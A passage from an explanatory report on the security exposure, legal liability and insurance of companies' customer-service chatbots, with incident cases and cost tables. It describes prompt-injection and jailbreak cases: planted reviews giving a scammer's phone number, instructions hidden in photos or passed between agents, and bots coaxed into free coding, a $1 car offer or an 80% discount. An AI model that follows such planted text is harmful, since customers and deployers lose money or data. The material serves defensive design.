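A customer might write that her new shoes pinch and ask for a refund. The model finds the likely order in her list of orders and picks a reason from a fixed set. The web page then shows a button with the order, the amount and the last digits of her card. When she presses it, her browser sends the request straight to the refund system, which makes all its checks without using the model. She then gets a confirmation with standard wording.

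The identity check also has to cover changes to the account. If the bot could replace the email address that receives the second proof, an attacker could take over the account first, as happened at Meta. The redesigned bot therefore can't change contact details, so a customer who has lost access to her email has to go through an employee.

The caps limit the shop's losses even if every other defense fails. An attacker with a thousand stolen accounts and a prompt injection that always works could still take no more than $2,000 a day, and the shop would notice when the bot hit its limit. This works only if the payment system enforces the cap and counts every refund toward it, however the request arrived. An attacker could still use up the cap every morning and leave honest customers waiting for staff.

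An employee handles refund requests that involve expensive shoes, late returns or lost cards. The employee sees the facts from the order record and the customer's own words, clearly marked as such. A summary by the model would be quicker to read, but an attacker could influence it. Sending more cases to staff makes the bot safer but less useful, so the shop has to decide where to set the limit. If most refunds go to staff, a web form may be better than a bot.

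A competent web developer could have built nearly everything in the right-hand column before language models existed. Ordinary engineering therefore provides most of the protection for a bot with a few well-defined jobs, as people who blame ordinary flaws would expect. The main thing the developer needs to know about AI is that an attacker may be controlling the model, so no check can depend on it.

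An agent that answers emails or researches sales leads is harder to protect, because software can't look up which email it should send next the way it can look up the correct amount of a refund. Such agents need newer designs like CaMeL, or much narrower permissions, so the case for treating AI security as a separate discipline is stronger here.

### Injections that would still get through

The redesigned bot can still give harmful replies. An attacker may get it to insult the shop's customers, then post a screenshot. If the bot reads product reviews, a criminal can plant one that makes it give customers his phone number as the refund helpline. A customer could then give him her card number even though the refund system was working correctly.

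Stricter designs have this problem too. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book a hotel whose reviews included an attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the attacker's recommendation. No rule forbade this, because showing reviews to users was part of the agent's job.

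An injection can also change a decision that the design leaves to a model. Suppose the shop refunds damaged shoes without asking for them back, and a model judges the damage from the customer's photo. Text in the photo could make the model answer "damaged". The attacker would get up to $100 refunded to his own card, and could repeat this until he reached the monthly cap. A photo of somebody else's damaged shoes, with no injected text, might work just as well.

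The most dangerous injection may be one that the bot passes on when it hands off an unusual case. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how text can gain authority as it passes between agents. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and a coordinating agent copied it into a message to a second agent, which sent notifications. The second agent treated the message as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though CaMeL protected each agent separately. After the researchers changed the system so that agents passed such text separately from instructions, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded.

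The same could happen at the shoe shop without a second bot. An attacker asks for a refund too large for the bot to approve and hides an instruction in his explanation. The bot correctly passes the case to an employee. She is busy and asks her own AI assistant, which can approve refunds of any size, to handle it.

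## Which businesses are exposed when AI serves their customers

What a chatbot does is usually a better guide to how much a company can lose through it than the company's industry. A shoe shop whose bot pays refunds is more exposed through it than a bank whose bot only explains opening hours. Chipotle and McDonald's both sell fast food, and both have public chatbots. People who misused Chipotle's ordering bot got free help with their programming. Two researchers who examined the bot that takes job applications for McDonald's restaurants found a way to read the personal details in about 64 million applications.

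### Five questions about a bot

A company can work out most of a bot's exposure before anyone attacks it, by answering five questions:

1. Who can write to it? A public chat window accepts text from anyone. A bot behind a login may still take in strangers' text if it reads reviews, emails or forms.
2. What can it read? The answer has to include everything its connections could open, even if the bot never normally shows it to anyone.
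3. What can it do? Some bots only write replies, while others issue discounts, pay refunds or change passwords.
4. Can the company undo what it does? A shop can cancel an order before it ships, but it can't make a stranger forget somebody's medical history.
5. How many customers does one flaw reach? Some tricks affect only the attacker's own chat. A flaw in a vendor's platform can affect every customer of every company that uses it.

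The table lists answers to these questions for a typical bot in each of nine jobs. Real bots vary, so a deployer should replace these with answers for its own bot.

| Job | Who can write to it | What it can read | What it can do | Can the company undo it? | Reach of one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from help pages | Anyone | Public pages | Write replies | Mostly | One chat, or every visitor if someone plants text in a page |
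| Order lookup | Customers, and anyone whose reviews it reads | Names, addresses, purchases | Show records | No, once a stranger has read them | Every customer, if an authorisation check is missing |
| Sales quotes | Anyone | Prices and discount rules | Offer a price or a discount code | Usually, until the goods ship | Every order by someone who knows the trick |
| Refunds | Customers | Orders and payments | Pay out money | Sometimes | As many refunds as the payment system allows |
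| Account recovery | Anyone who claims to be locked out | Contact details | Change who controls an account | The owner can get the account back, but not the privacy of its messages | Every account without a second proof of identity |
| Job applications | Anyone | Applicants' contact details and answers | Record answers, arrange interviews | Not a leak | Every applicant on the vendor's platform |
| Patient intake | Anyone who poses as a patient | Symptoms and medical history | Pass a summary to staff | Not a leak, and perhaps not a wrong treatment | Every patient on the same system |
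| Banking | Customers, and anyone who sends them a payment with a message | Balances and payments | Move money, block cards | Often not | Every customer, if a check is missing |
| Telephone agent | Anyone with a phone | Whatever its job requires, plus recordings | Whatever its job requires | Depends on the job | Every caller whose recording is in the same store |

Industry still matters, mainly because it determines what the records contain. A leaked clinic appointment can hurt someone more than a leaked plumbing appointment, even if both businesses use the same chatbot software.

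### Bots as free access to a paid model

The mildest attack on a public bot is to use it as a free language model. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers noticed Pepper, Chipotle's ordering bot, would answer programming questions. Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window communicated with its server, which let other software send requests to the server directly. Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to a popular programming tool and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed the bot to stop this.

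An attacker doesn't always need that much skill. At a conference in Prague, the Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso asked a comics shop's bot for some computer code, and it refused. When he included the request in a question about choosing a comic, it wrote the code. Brejlová reports in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers") that he also showed how to offer such a bot's services to other users. He got a biscuit recipe and a short science fiction story from the altered bot.

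The cost depends heavily on how much text each request contains, because model providers charge by the token. Suppose the deployer pays $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output. A stray question might use 2,000 tokens of input, most of them the bot's own instructions and help pages, and 500 of output. It would cost

2,000 × $0.000001 + 500 × $0.000005 = $0.0045.

A programming tool costs more because it sends large amounts of code with each request and makes hundreds of requests a day.

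| Use | Input and output tokens per request | Requests a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 visitors ask one stray question each | 2,000 and 500 | 1,000 | $4.50 |
| One programmer works through the bot | 50,000 and 1,000 | 500 | $27.50 |
| 100 programmers do the same | 50,000 and 1,000 | 50,000 | $2,750 |

A hundred programmers would therefore cost about $82,500 over 30 days. All of these figures, including the token prices, are assumptions, and the bill is proportional to the price of the model. Discounts for text that the provider has recently processed could lower the bill a good deal. ChipotlAI Max had 824 stars on GitHub when Gizmodo wrote about it, but a star is a bookmark, and most of the people who starred it may never have used it. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Gizmodo that the activity didn't meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs.

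Lev-Aritz was more concerned about Dezendorf's step-by-step guide to doing the same with other companies' bots, including those of Home Depot and Expedia. That also seems to be the greater concern for cost, because a few curious customers add little to the bill, while a published tool can bring in heavy users who have no interest in the company's products.

Simple limits remove most of the risk. If the server rejects long messages and allows each visitor 20 a day, a visitor costs at most about 9 cents a day under the same assumptions. Someone posing as a thousand visitors would still cost the company only about $90 a day. Alonso also warns that criminals may want to use such bots as tools. The model provider would then see their requests coming from the shop's account, which could be a bigger problem for the shop than the bill.

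### Offers that nobody had to honour

In a famous early episode involving a company chatbot, Chris Bakke got the ChatGPT-powered bot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to accept $1 for a new Tahoe worth $58,195 in December 2023. Its reply called the offer legally binding. The dealership never honoured it, according to *Chatbot Case Study*, from the marketing blog Cut the SaaS. The Decoder reported that the chat on the dealership's website was disabled soon afterwards.

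In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, got the company's chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of its chat.

Nobody got a car, money or anyone else's data. The harm was a few days of ridicule and the loss of a bot that wasn't working well. These cases show how easily people could steer the bots of that time, but not how much damage an attack can do.

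A later case came closer to costing a business money. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British firm's bot to offer a discount and then keep increasing it. When the discount reached 80%, the bot produced a coupon code. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the firm cancelled. The story rests on a social media post, so it may be incomplete or untrue.

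If the account is true, the firm avoided the loss because somebody noticed the order before the goods left. A shop that accepts any discount code its bot writes and ships orders automatically might not notice until many customers had shared the trick. As with refunds, ordinary software should set the largest discount, whatever the bot has promised.

### Bots that handle records, money and accounts

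Account recovery has the worst record of the nine jobs, because of the takeovers of up to 20,225 Instagram accounts. A single fraudulent recovery also lets an attacker do everything the customer could, such as read the account's history, place orders and ask for refunds.

Refund bots should attract thieves too, since the reward is money. CX Today's *When AI Agents Take Actions* calls an agent that can reset credentials, change contact details or authorise refunds a high-value target. A search found no documented thefts of refunds through a support bot. The closest case is De Ceukelaire's test, in which an agent paid out $4,200. Unit 42 gives a hypothetical example of a fraudster using an AI shopping system to get a refund for an item that was not properly returned.

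The lack of cases may mean that many refund bots have limits that work, or that shops record the thefts as ordinary returns fraud. Thieves may also not bother with the bots because lying to a human employee is easy enough.

An attack on a patient intake assistant could affect someone's health as well as their privacy. Nagaraja and Bahsi modelled attacks on a healthcare assistant with three aims: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patients' records and cutting off access to the system. In a simplified example of a leak, the attacker has to gain control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's messages, before he can inject an instruction. A clinic that lets anybody start an intake chat makes the first step very easy, so it has to protect itself by limiting what the assistant can open.

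A banking bot could give an attacker direct access to money, but banks already have defences such as transfer limits and a second proof of identity, which help only if they also apply to the bot's requests. The closest cases to an attack on a patient intake or banking bot are simulations.

Telephone agents also create recordings, which are an additional asset. Security Magazine's *3.7M Records Exposed, Many Belonging to Sears Home Services* (March 2026) reported that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler had found three publicly accessible databases from the AI assistant that answered calls and chats for Sears Home Services, an American repair service. SC Media reported nearly 1.4 million audio recordings and more than 2.1 million text files with scheduling conversations. The records dated from 2024 to 2026.

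Fowler's *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* lists names, addresses, emails and phone numbers among the personal details discovered. The discovery doesn't show that a criminal copied any of it. But someone who did would know which appliance a customer owned and when she had called about it, and could use that to make a convincing fake repair call. The recordings could also help with cloning customers' voices.

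People could reach those databases without tricking the assistant. A company that considers only what its phone agent might say to a caller will overlook the risk that someone could access years of stored conversations.

### Paradox.ai and the McDonald's job applications

A flaw at one chatbot vendor can affect many companies. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. The bot's vendor, Paradox.ai, makes hiring bots for many large companies. Olivia collects applicants' contact details, asks which shifts they can work and gives them a personality test.

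In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, their post on ian.sh, describes how they tried prompt injection on Olivia and failed. The bot seemed to choose from a list of prepared replies.

The researchers had more luck with the login page for restaurant owners, which had a small link for Paradox.ai's own staff. They got in through that link by typing "123456" as both the username and the password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant with no real applicants. They then applied for a job there and watched how the page fetched their application from the server.

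Every application had a number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server sent them a real applicant's name, email address and phone number, along with a token that would have let them log in as that person. The server had checked that they were logged in, but not whether their restaurant was allowed to access that application.

The figure of 64 million seems to come from this numbering. If so, it counts applications rather than people, so someone who applied to three restaurants would count three times. It also includes every record the researchers could have read. Paradox.ai said they had viewed and downloaded only five chats with candidates' information, that no other outsider had used the account, and that nobody had logged in to it since 2019. The password stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it, and Paradox.ai confirmed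 the next day that it had fixed both flaws. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's also called the effect limited, citing the five records.

The known harm was tiny only because the people who found the flaw were honest. A criminal could have used the applications to send fake offers to people waiting to hear about a job.

Olivia's limited replies protected it well against the attack that most people associate with chatbots, but they did nothing about the missing authorisation check or the vendor's passwords. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware had recently stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's computer. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for several clients' accounts, including those of Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai said that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required stronger logins since 2020.

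A deployer would have struggled to learn any of this in advance. Paradox.ai passed audits for two well-known security standards in 2019, but it told Krebs on Security that it didn't hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time. Its annual penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, also missed the test account. An audit certificate has some value, but a restaurant owner would have learned very little from this one about the risk to applicants.

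### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift was a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To pass on the information it collected, it needed access to other systems, such as a company's customer records at Salesforce. Companies granted this access with OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service use another without a password. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the tokens for all of these companies.

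According to The Record's *Salesloft*, a hacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and spent months studying its systems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attackers then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, so they didn't need to message any company's chatbot.

From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they mainly wanted to find more passwords and keys. They searched the stolen records for these because customers and staff sometimes paste them into support requests. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers also stole tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft's products, including Slack and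 OpenAI.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company, published a detailed account of a data theft it suffered. It had used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors contact it, a seemingly low-risk use, but Drift's connection to Salesforce also gave access to Cloudflare's support cases. The attacker entered on 12 August and spent several days learning how the records were organised. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the copying job to hide the theft.

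Cloudflare searched the stolen text for its own access keys and found 104 that customers could have used to control its services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesloft had cut the connections on 20 August, three days after the copying, but Cloudflare didn't learn it was a victim until 23 August.

Google knew of at least 700 victims, according to The Record, but by early September only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the theft affected them. The 22 included the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Tenable, Zscaler and Proofpoint, whose expertise in protecting their own systems couldn't protect tokens held by another company.

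Companies that used the same bot didn't all lose the same things. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched and that the attackers could have reached only one email account, through a separate Drift connection. Cloudflare is also a technology company and bought from the same vendor, so the difference in their losses probably had more to do with what each connection gave access to than with their industry.

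A company that tested Drift by chatting with it would have seen no sign that it could read confidential data. To find the exposure, the company had to check the permissions of Drift's token. After the attack, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, issued new keys and began to replace them weekly. It also recommends giving each connection the least access it needs, which would have reduced the loss even if Salesloft had made the same mistakes.

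Salesloft and Clari announced on 6 March 2026 that they would gradually retire Drift, according to Guilfoyle, a support executive writing for a competitor. The announcement came after the theft, but that doesn't prove the theft caused the decision.

### The closest case for each job

The table lists what an attacker could take in each job and the closest case. Only some of these cases had real victims.

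| Job | Asset at risk | Attacker's gain | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from help pages | Reputation and the bill for the model | Free use of the model, or a way to mislead visitors | Test: Eurostar's bot revealed its system prompt |
| Order lookup | Customers' personal details | Data to sell or use in fraud | Test: Tenable's own booking agent showed card details |
| Sales quotes | Profit | Cheap goods | Reported: an 80% discount on an order that the firm cancelled |
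| Refunds | Cash | Money | Test: an agent paid $4,200; no theft found |
| Account recovery | Control of accounts | Accounts to use or resell | Attack: up to 20,225 Instagram accounts |
| Job applications | Applicants' personal details | People to target with fake job offers | Test: researchers viewed five chats on McHire |
| Patient intake | Medical records and patients' health | Material for blackmail, or a way to cause harm | Simulation: a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records |
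| Banking | Money and account details | Transfers to the attacker | Simulation: injections during banking tasks |
| Telephone agent | Recordings and whatever its job involves | Material for impersonation | Leak: Sears Home Services; no known thief |

Drift doesn't fit in one row because its customers connected it to different systems. A contact bot that reads only public pages belongs in the first row, but Cloudflare's was as exposed as one that looks up customers' records.

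### Small firms and large ones

The plugin study by Kaya and colleagues covered tools for small deployers, so it can't show whether large firms that build their own bots do better. But the known cases suggest these large firms have different problems.

A small firm's plugin can usually do very little, so a single shop may have little to lose. But thousands of shops use the same plugin, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try to exploit that flaw at all of them until the vendor fixes it.

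A large firm that builds its own bot can design it around its own systems and pay people to test it. But it may also connect the bot to far more systems, so one mistake, like Meta's, can put millions of customers at risk.

Many companies fall between these two descriptions. Cloudflare is a large technology company, but it used a vendor's bot. A McDonald's franchisee may own a single restaurant, but its applicants' details were in the same system as those of thousands of other restaurants.

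A business's exposure probably depends more on its control over what its AI connects to than on its size. A small shop can't inspect a vendor's servers, but it can refuse to connect its customer records to a bot that only answers questions about opening hours. It can also delete old chats and ask the vendor whether one client's login can open another client's data. A large firm can demand a better answer to that question, but McDonald's evidently didn't get one in time.

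### Figures by industry

Reliable figures for individual industries are hard to find. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* warns that lenders rushing to adopt AI could face more damaging incidents, and cites IBM's 2025 figure of 13% for breaches involving a company's own AI. But that figure covers many industries, so it doesn't show that banks are more exposed than shops or hospitals.

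Splitting IBM's sample by industry would show little about which businesses are most exposed. Thirteen per cent of its 600 organisations is 78, so ten industries of equal size would have about eight cases each. Even at the 2026 rate of roughly 20%, the margin of error for an industry with 60 organisations would run from about 10% to 30%. That range doesn't account for organisations that never noticed an attack.

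Adoption figures don't help identify which businesses are exposed either. In the British survey, a bank that uses AI to summarise meetings and a bank that lets it move customers' money would both count as AI users.

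## Who pays when a company's AI application is attacked

When an attack on a support bot succeeds, the deployer is usually the first to pay. It covers any refund the bot issued, pays the model provider for the tokens, and has its staff deal with the complaints. It can then try to pass the cost on to the chatbot vendor, the model provider or an insurer. Customers bear some of the harm themselves when their addresses leak or their accounts disappear. A company has less reason to add an authorisation check if others bear the losses from not having one.

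### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot concerns an honest customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no claims after the trip. Moffatt bought flights there and back and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada didn't pay.

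Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's description of the argument, though news stories have often attributed it to Air Canada.

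Rivers rejected it. He held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Rivers made two mistakes of $10 in his addition. By his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

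Lawyers have been cautious about how much the *Moffatt* ruling establishes. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as a small step from earlier law on automated tools. Air Canada raised a defence based on its contract terms but never submitted them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether they would have protected the company.

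The case involved no attacker, so it is of limited use to a company whose bot someone has manipulated. Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance, and a person who tricked a bot into giving an answer can't easily claim to have relied on it. The ruling is more useful to an innocent customer who gets a criminal's phone number from the bot because of a planted review. Under Rivers's reasoning, the company is responsible for its website, but the customer would still have to prove that the company had been careless. That should become easier as planted reviews become better known.

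### Bargains with a manipulated bot

Chris Bakke, who got a Chevrolet dealer's bot to offer him a Tahoe for $1, almost certainly had no enforceable contract. The bot's involvement alone would not have prevented one, because most US states have a law under which a person and an "electronic agent" can make a binding contract without any employee looking at it, as happens in ordinary online purchases.

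Bakke would have had difficulty enforcing the offer because courts ask how an offer looks to a reasonable person. No reasonable person thinks a dealer seriously means to sell a new car for $1, and Bakke himself had told the bot to call its offers legally binding.

The law of mistake gives the company a second defence. One side generally can't escape a contract just because it made a mistake. But in English law, and in countries that follow it, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other knew it. In a Singapore case from 2005, an online shop accidentally priced laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the Court of Appeal held that the contracts were void because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

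American courts can also let a party cancel a contract it made by mistake if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a California car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The state's supreme court let the dealer cancel the sale, although the buyer hadn't known about the error. A buyer who deliberately caused the error would have a much weaker case.

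A company would probably find it harder to refuse to honor a smaller discount. One customer reportedly talked a British firm's bot into 80% off. If he had stopped at 20%, he could have argued that shops often give that much to people who ask. As far as anyone knows, he told no lies, and haggling is legal. A court might also decide that a company that lets a bot set prices has accepted the risk that it will set them badly.

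It would be harder still if the customer used an AI agent to haggle. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), another Singapore case, two companies' trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault. The court looked at what the winning side's programmer had known when he wrote the program. He hadn't known that the other side would make a mistake, so the trades stood. That approach suited a program that always did the same thing with the same input, but it fits poorly with an agent that can produce tricks nobody programmed, because its owner may not know that it used one.

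Even a strong legal defence helps a shop much less after it has shipped the goods. The shop then has to find the customer and sue, which few shops will do over a purchase as small as a pair of shoes.

### Data-security and breach law

The most important legal duties for a company running an ordinary support bot come from general data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, an organisation that handles personal data must protect it with security appropriate to the risk. It must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must tell them as well. The deployer normally carries these duties because it decides why and how to use the data. A chatbot vendor that handles the data on the deployer's behalf must also keep it secure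 and report breaches to the deployer.

A company can't avoid liability simply by blaming the attacker. In 2023, after hackers had stolen millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must prove its security was appropriate, although a theft alone doesn't prove it was inadequate. Victims may also claim compensation for a well-founded fear that someone will misuse their data. A shop that relied on a system prompt to stop customers from seeing each other's orders would find it hard to prove its security was appropriate, given how much has been published on prompt injection.

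Irish regulators, who supervise many American technology companies in Europe, have fined companies for mistakes that had nothing to do with AI. Matheson's *DPC Adopts Broad Interpretation of Definition of “Personal Data Breach”* describes a €91 million fine on Meta, which had accidentally stored users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. The regulator counted this as a breach because Meta's own employees could have read the passwords. On that reading, a deployer that discovers it has left customers' records open may have a breach to report even if no criminal has accessed them.

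Arthur Cox's *Data Protection Enforcement in Ireland* lists another Irish inquiry into Meta, over a 2018 breach that is closer to the Instagram takeovers. Attackers used a software bug to steal the login tokens of about 29 million Facebook accounts, about three million of them in Europe. In December 2024, the regulator announced fines totalling €251 million, or roughly €84 for each European account.

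According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the Irish data protection regulator received 16,160 new cases that year and imposed €530.77 million in fines. Of that total, €530 million was a single fine on TikTok for transferring data to China. Small deployers are unlikely to face a fine that large.

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose poor security is unfair or whose promises about it are deceptive, and every state has a law requiring companies to notify people of breaches. But these state laws usually cover only specified kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, a bank account number or medical information. If the shoe shop's bot showed a stranger only names, addresses and shoe sizes, the shop might have to report it in Europe but not in most of the United States.

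### Rules written for AI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act places most of the responsibility for this on the "provider", meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. That could be the chatbot vendor, or a deployer that builds its own chatbot.

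An ordinary support bot isn't high-risk under the Act, even if it can pay refunds. The list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A hiring bot could therefore qualify if it evaluates applicants, but might not if it only arranges interview times. The requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and it is now expected to apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, which covers support bots but doesn't make them more secure.

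The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles and gives indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own code. ETSI, a European standards body, developed the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard cover ordinary support bots, and both are voluntary unless a contract or another law requires them. They may still matter in a dispute, because a regulator deciding whether a shop's security was "appropriate" can consider published guidance.

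| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover an ordinary support bot? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR: security and breach notification | Yes | Yes, if the bot handles personal data |
| US state laws on breach notification | Yes | Only if the leak includes the listed kinds of data |
| EU AI Act: cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Yes, from its start date | Usually not |
| UK code of practice | No | Yes |
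| ETSI EN 304 223 | Not by itself | Yes |

A new EU law on defective products may move some of the cost to suppliers. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim from the maker without proving carelessness, even if an attacker exploited the defect, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract. But the law covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A patient harmed by a hijacked intake assistant might have a claim, but a customer whose address leaked would have to rely on the GDPR.

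### What suppliers' contracts leave to the deployer

A deployer can usually recover very little of its loss from its model provider. In their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. They also made customers responsible for how they used the model's output. Both offered to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but that doesn't help a shop whose chatbot has disclosed someone's address.

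Model providers have a fair argument for such terms, since a provider that charges a fraction of a cent per message can't insure every shop against a missing authorisation check. The argument is weaker when the model itself fails, for instance by following instructions in a planted review that it was trained to ignore. But no provider promises that its model will resist every injection, so the deployer would struggle to show that the provider broke the contract.

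Chatbot vendors commonly use similar caps. Large customers can often negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, while a small shop has to accept the standard terms or find another vendor. Even then, the vendor may not have enough money to pay what it owes, because a theft like the one at Drift could lead to hundreds of claims at once.

These contracts only divide the loss between the companies that sign them. A shop can't use its vendor's terms as a defence against its own customers or a data protection regulator.

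### What insurers cover

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone, damages property or defames a competitor. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

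For a typical attack on a support bot, these exclusions probably change less than they seem to. General liability policies often excluded data breaches already, so a company would claim for a leak under its cyber policy. It is less clear whether a cyber policy covers an attack in which nobody broke in. Such policies often require a security failure or unauthorised access, and an insurer could argue that a customer who typed into a public chat window was authorised to use it. Cover for fraud can have a similar gap, because it often applies when a criminal deceives an *employee* into sending money. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether "employee" includes the bot.

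Other insurers have explicitly added AI to their policies. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition expanded its definition of a security failure to include events caused by AI, and its payment fraud cover to include instructions given through deepfakes. That wording mainly covers attacks carried out with AI, so a company could have "AI cover" and still not know whether it is insured against an attack on its own AI application.

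Dedicated policies are newer and mostly cover poor performance. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy backed by Lloyd's of London that can pay legal costs and damages if an AI tool does worse than expected. Such a policy might have covered Air Canada's error. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for AI agents to a security standard that includes testing against attacks. This approach seems more useful for attacks because the insurer can reward a company for fixing its bot.

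Suppose a small shop's bot leaks the orders of 5,000 customers. The shop spends $60,000 on lawyers, investigators and notices, and each customer loses time worth $10. The vendor was at fault, but its liability is capped at one year's fees, $3,600. The shop may also have a cyber insurance policy with a $10,000 deductible.

| Who pays | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | $56,400 | $10,000 |
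| Chatbot vendor | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Model provider | $0 | $0 |
| Insurer | $0 | $46,400 |
| Customers | $50,000 | $50,000 |

All of these amounts are invented, and the insurance column assumes that the insurer accepts the claim.

### After the Instagram takeovers

Meta notified state governments and also wrote to the victims. Its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June, warned them that the intruder might also have entered Facebook or Threads accounts connected to their Instagram account. It advised them to switch on two-factor authentication and watch for phishing. Meta apologised for "any concern this incident may have caused" but didn't mention compensation, and the Office of the Maine Attorney General recorded that Meta offered no identity theft protection.

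Web and news searches found no lawsuit or regulatory penalty over the takeovers, though a suit could have been filed without making the news. ClassActionU, a website that looks for plaintiffs, invited victims to join a possible class action, but that doesn't show that anyone has filed one. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* quotes a March 2026 blog post in which Meta said its AI support system could "prevent an account takeover" by noticing suspicious changes. Victims could argue that this marketing was misleading, but American courts generally also require proof of concrete harm, which is easier to provide for someone who lost a valuable username than for someone whose messages a stranger may have read.

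European law could also matter, depending on where the victims live. Meta counted 30 victims in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population. If the rate was the same across the country, only about 6,700 of the 20,225 victims lived in the United States, although Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places all of them there. This is a rough estimate from two small states, but if many of the remaining victims were in Europe, the Irish regulator could investigate as it did after the 2018 breach.

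Two other official actions against Meta were not responses to the takeovers. Augusta Free Press' *State AGs want Meta to address rise in fraudulent takeovers* reports that state attorneys general urged Meta in 2024 to hire more people to deal with hijacked accounts, two years before the takeovers through its support assistant. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), announced on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. That case is about AI-enabled fraud, not the security of Meta's support assistant, and could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

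### Whether deployers pay enough to care

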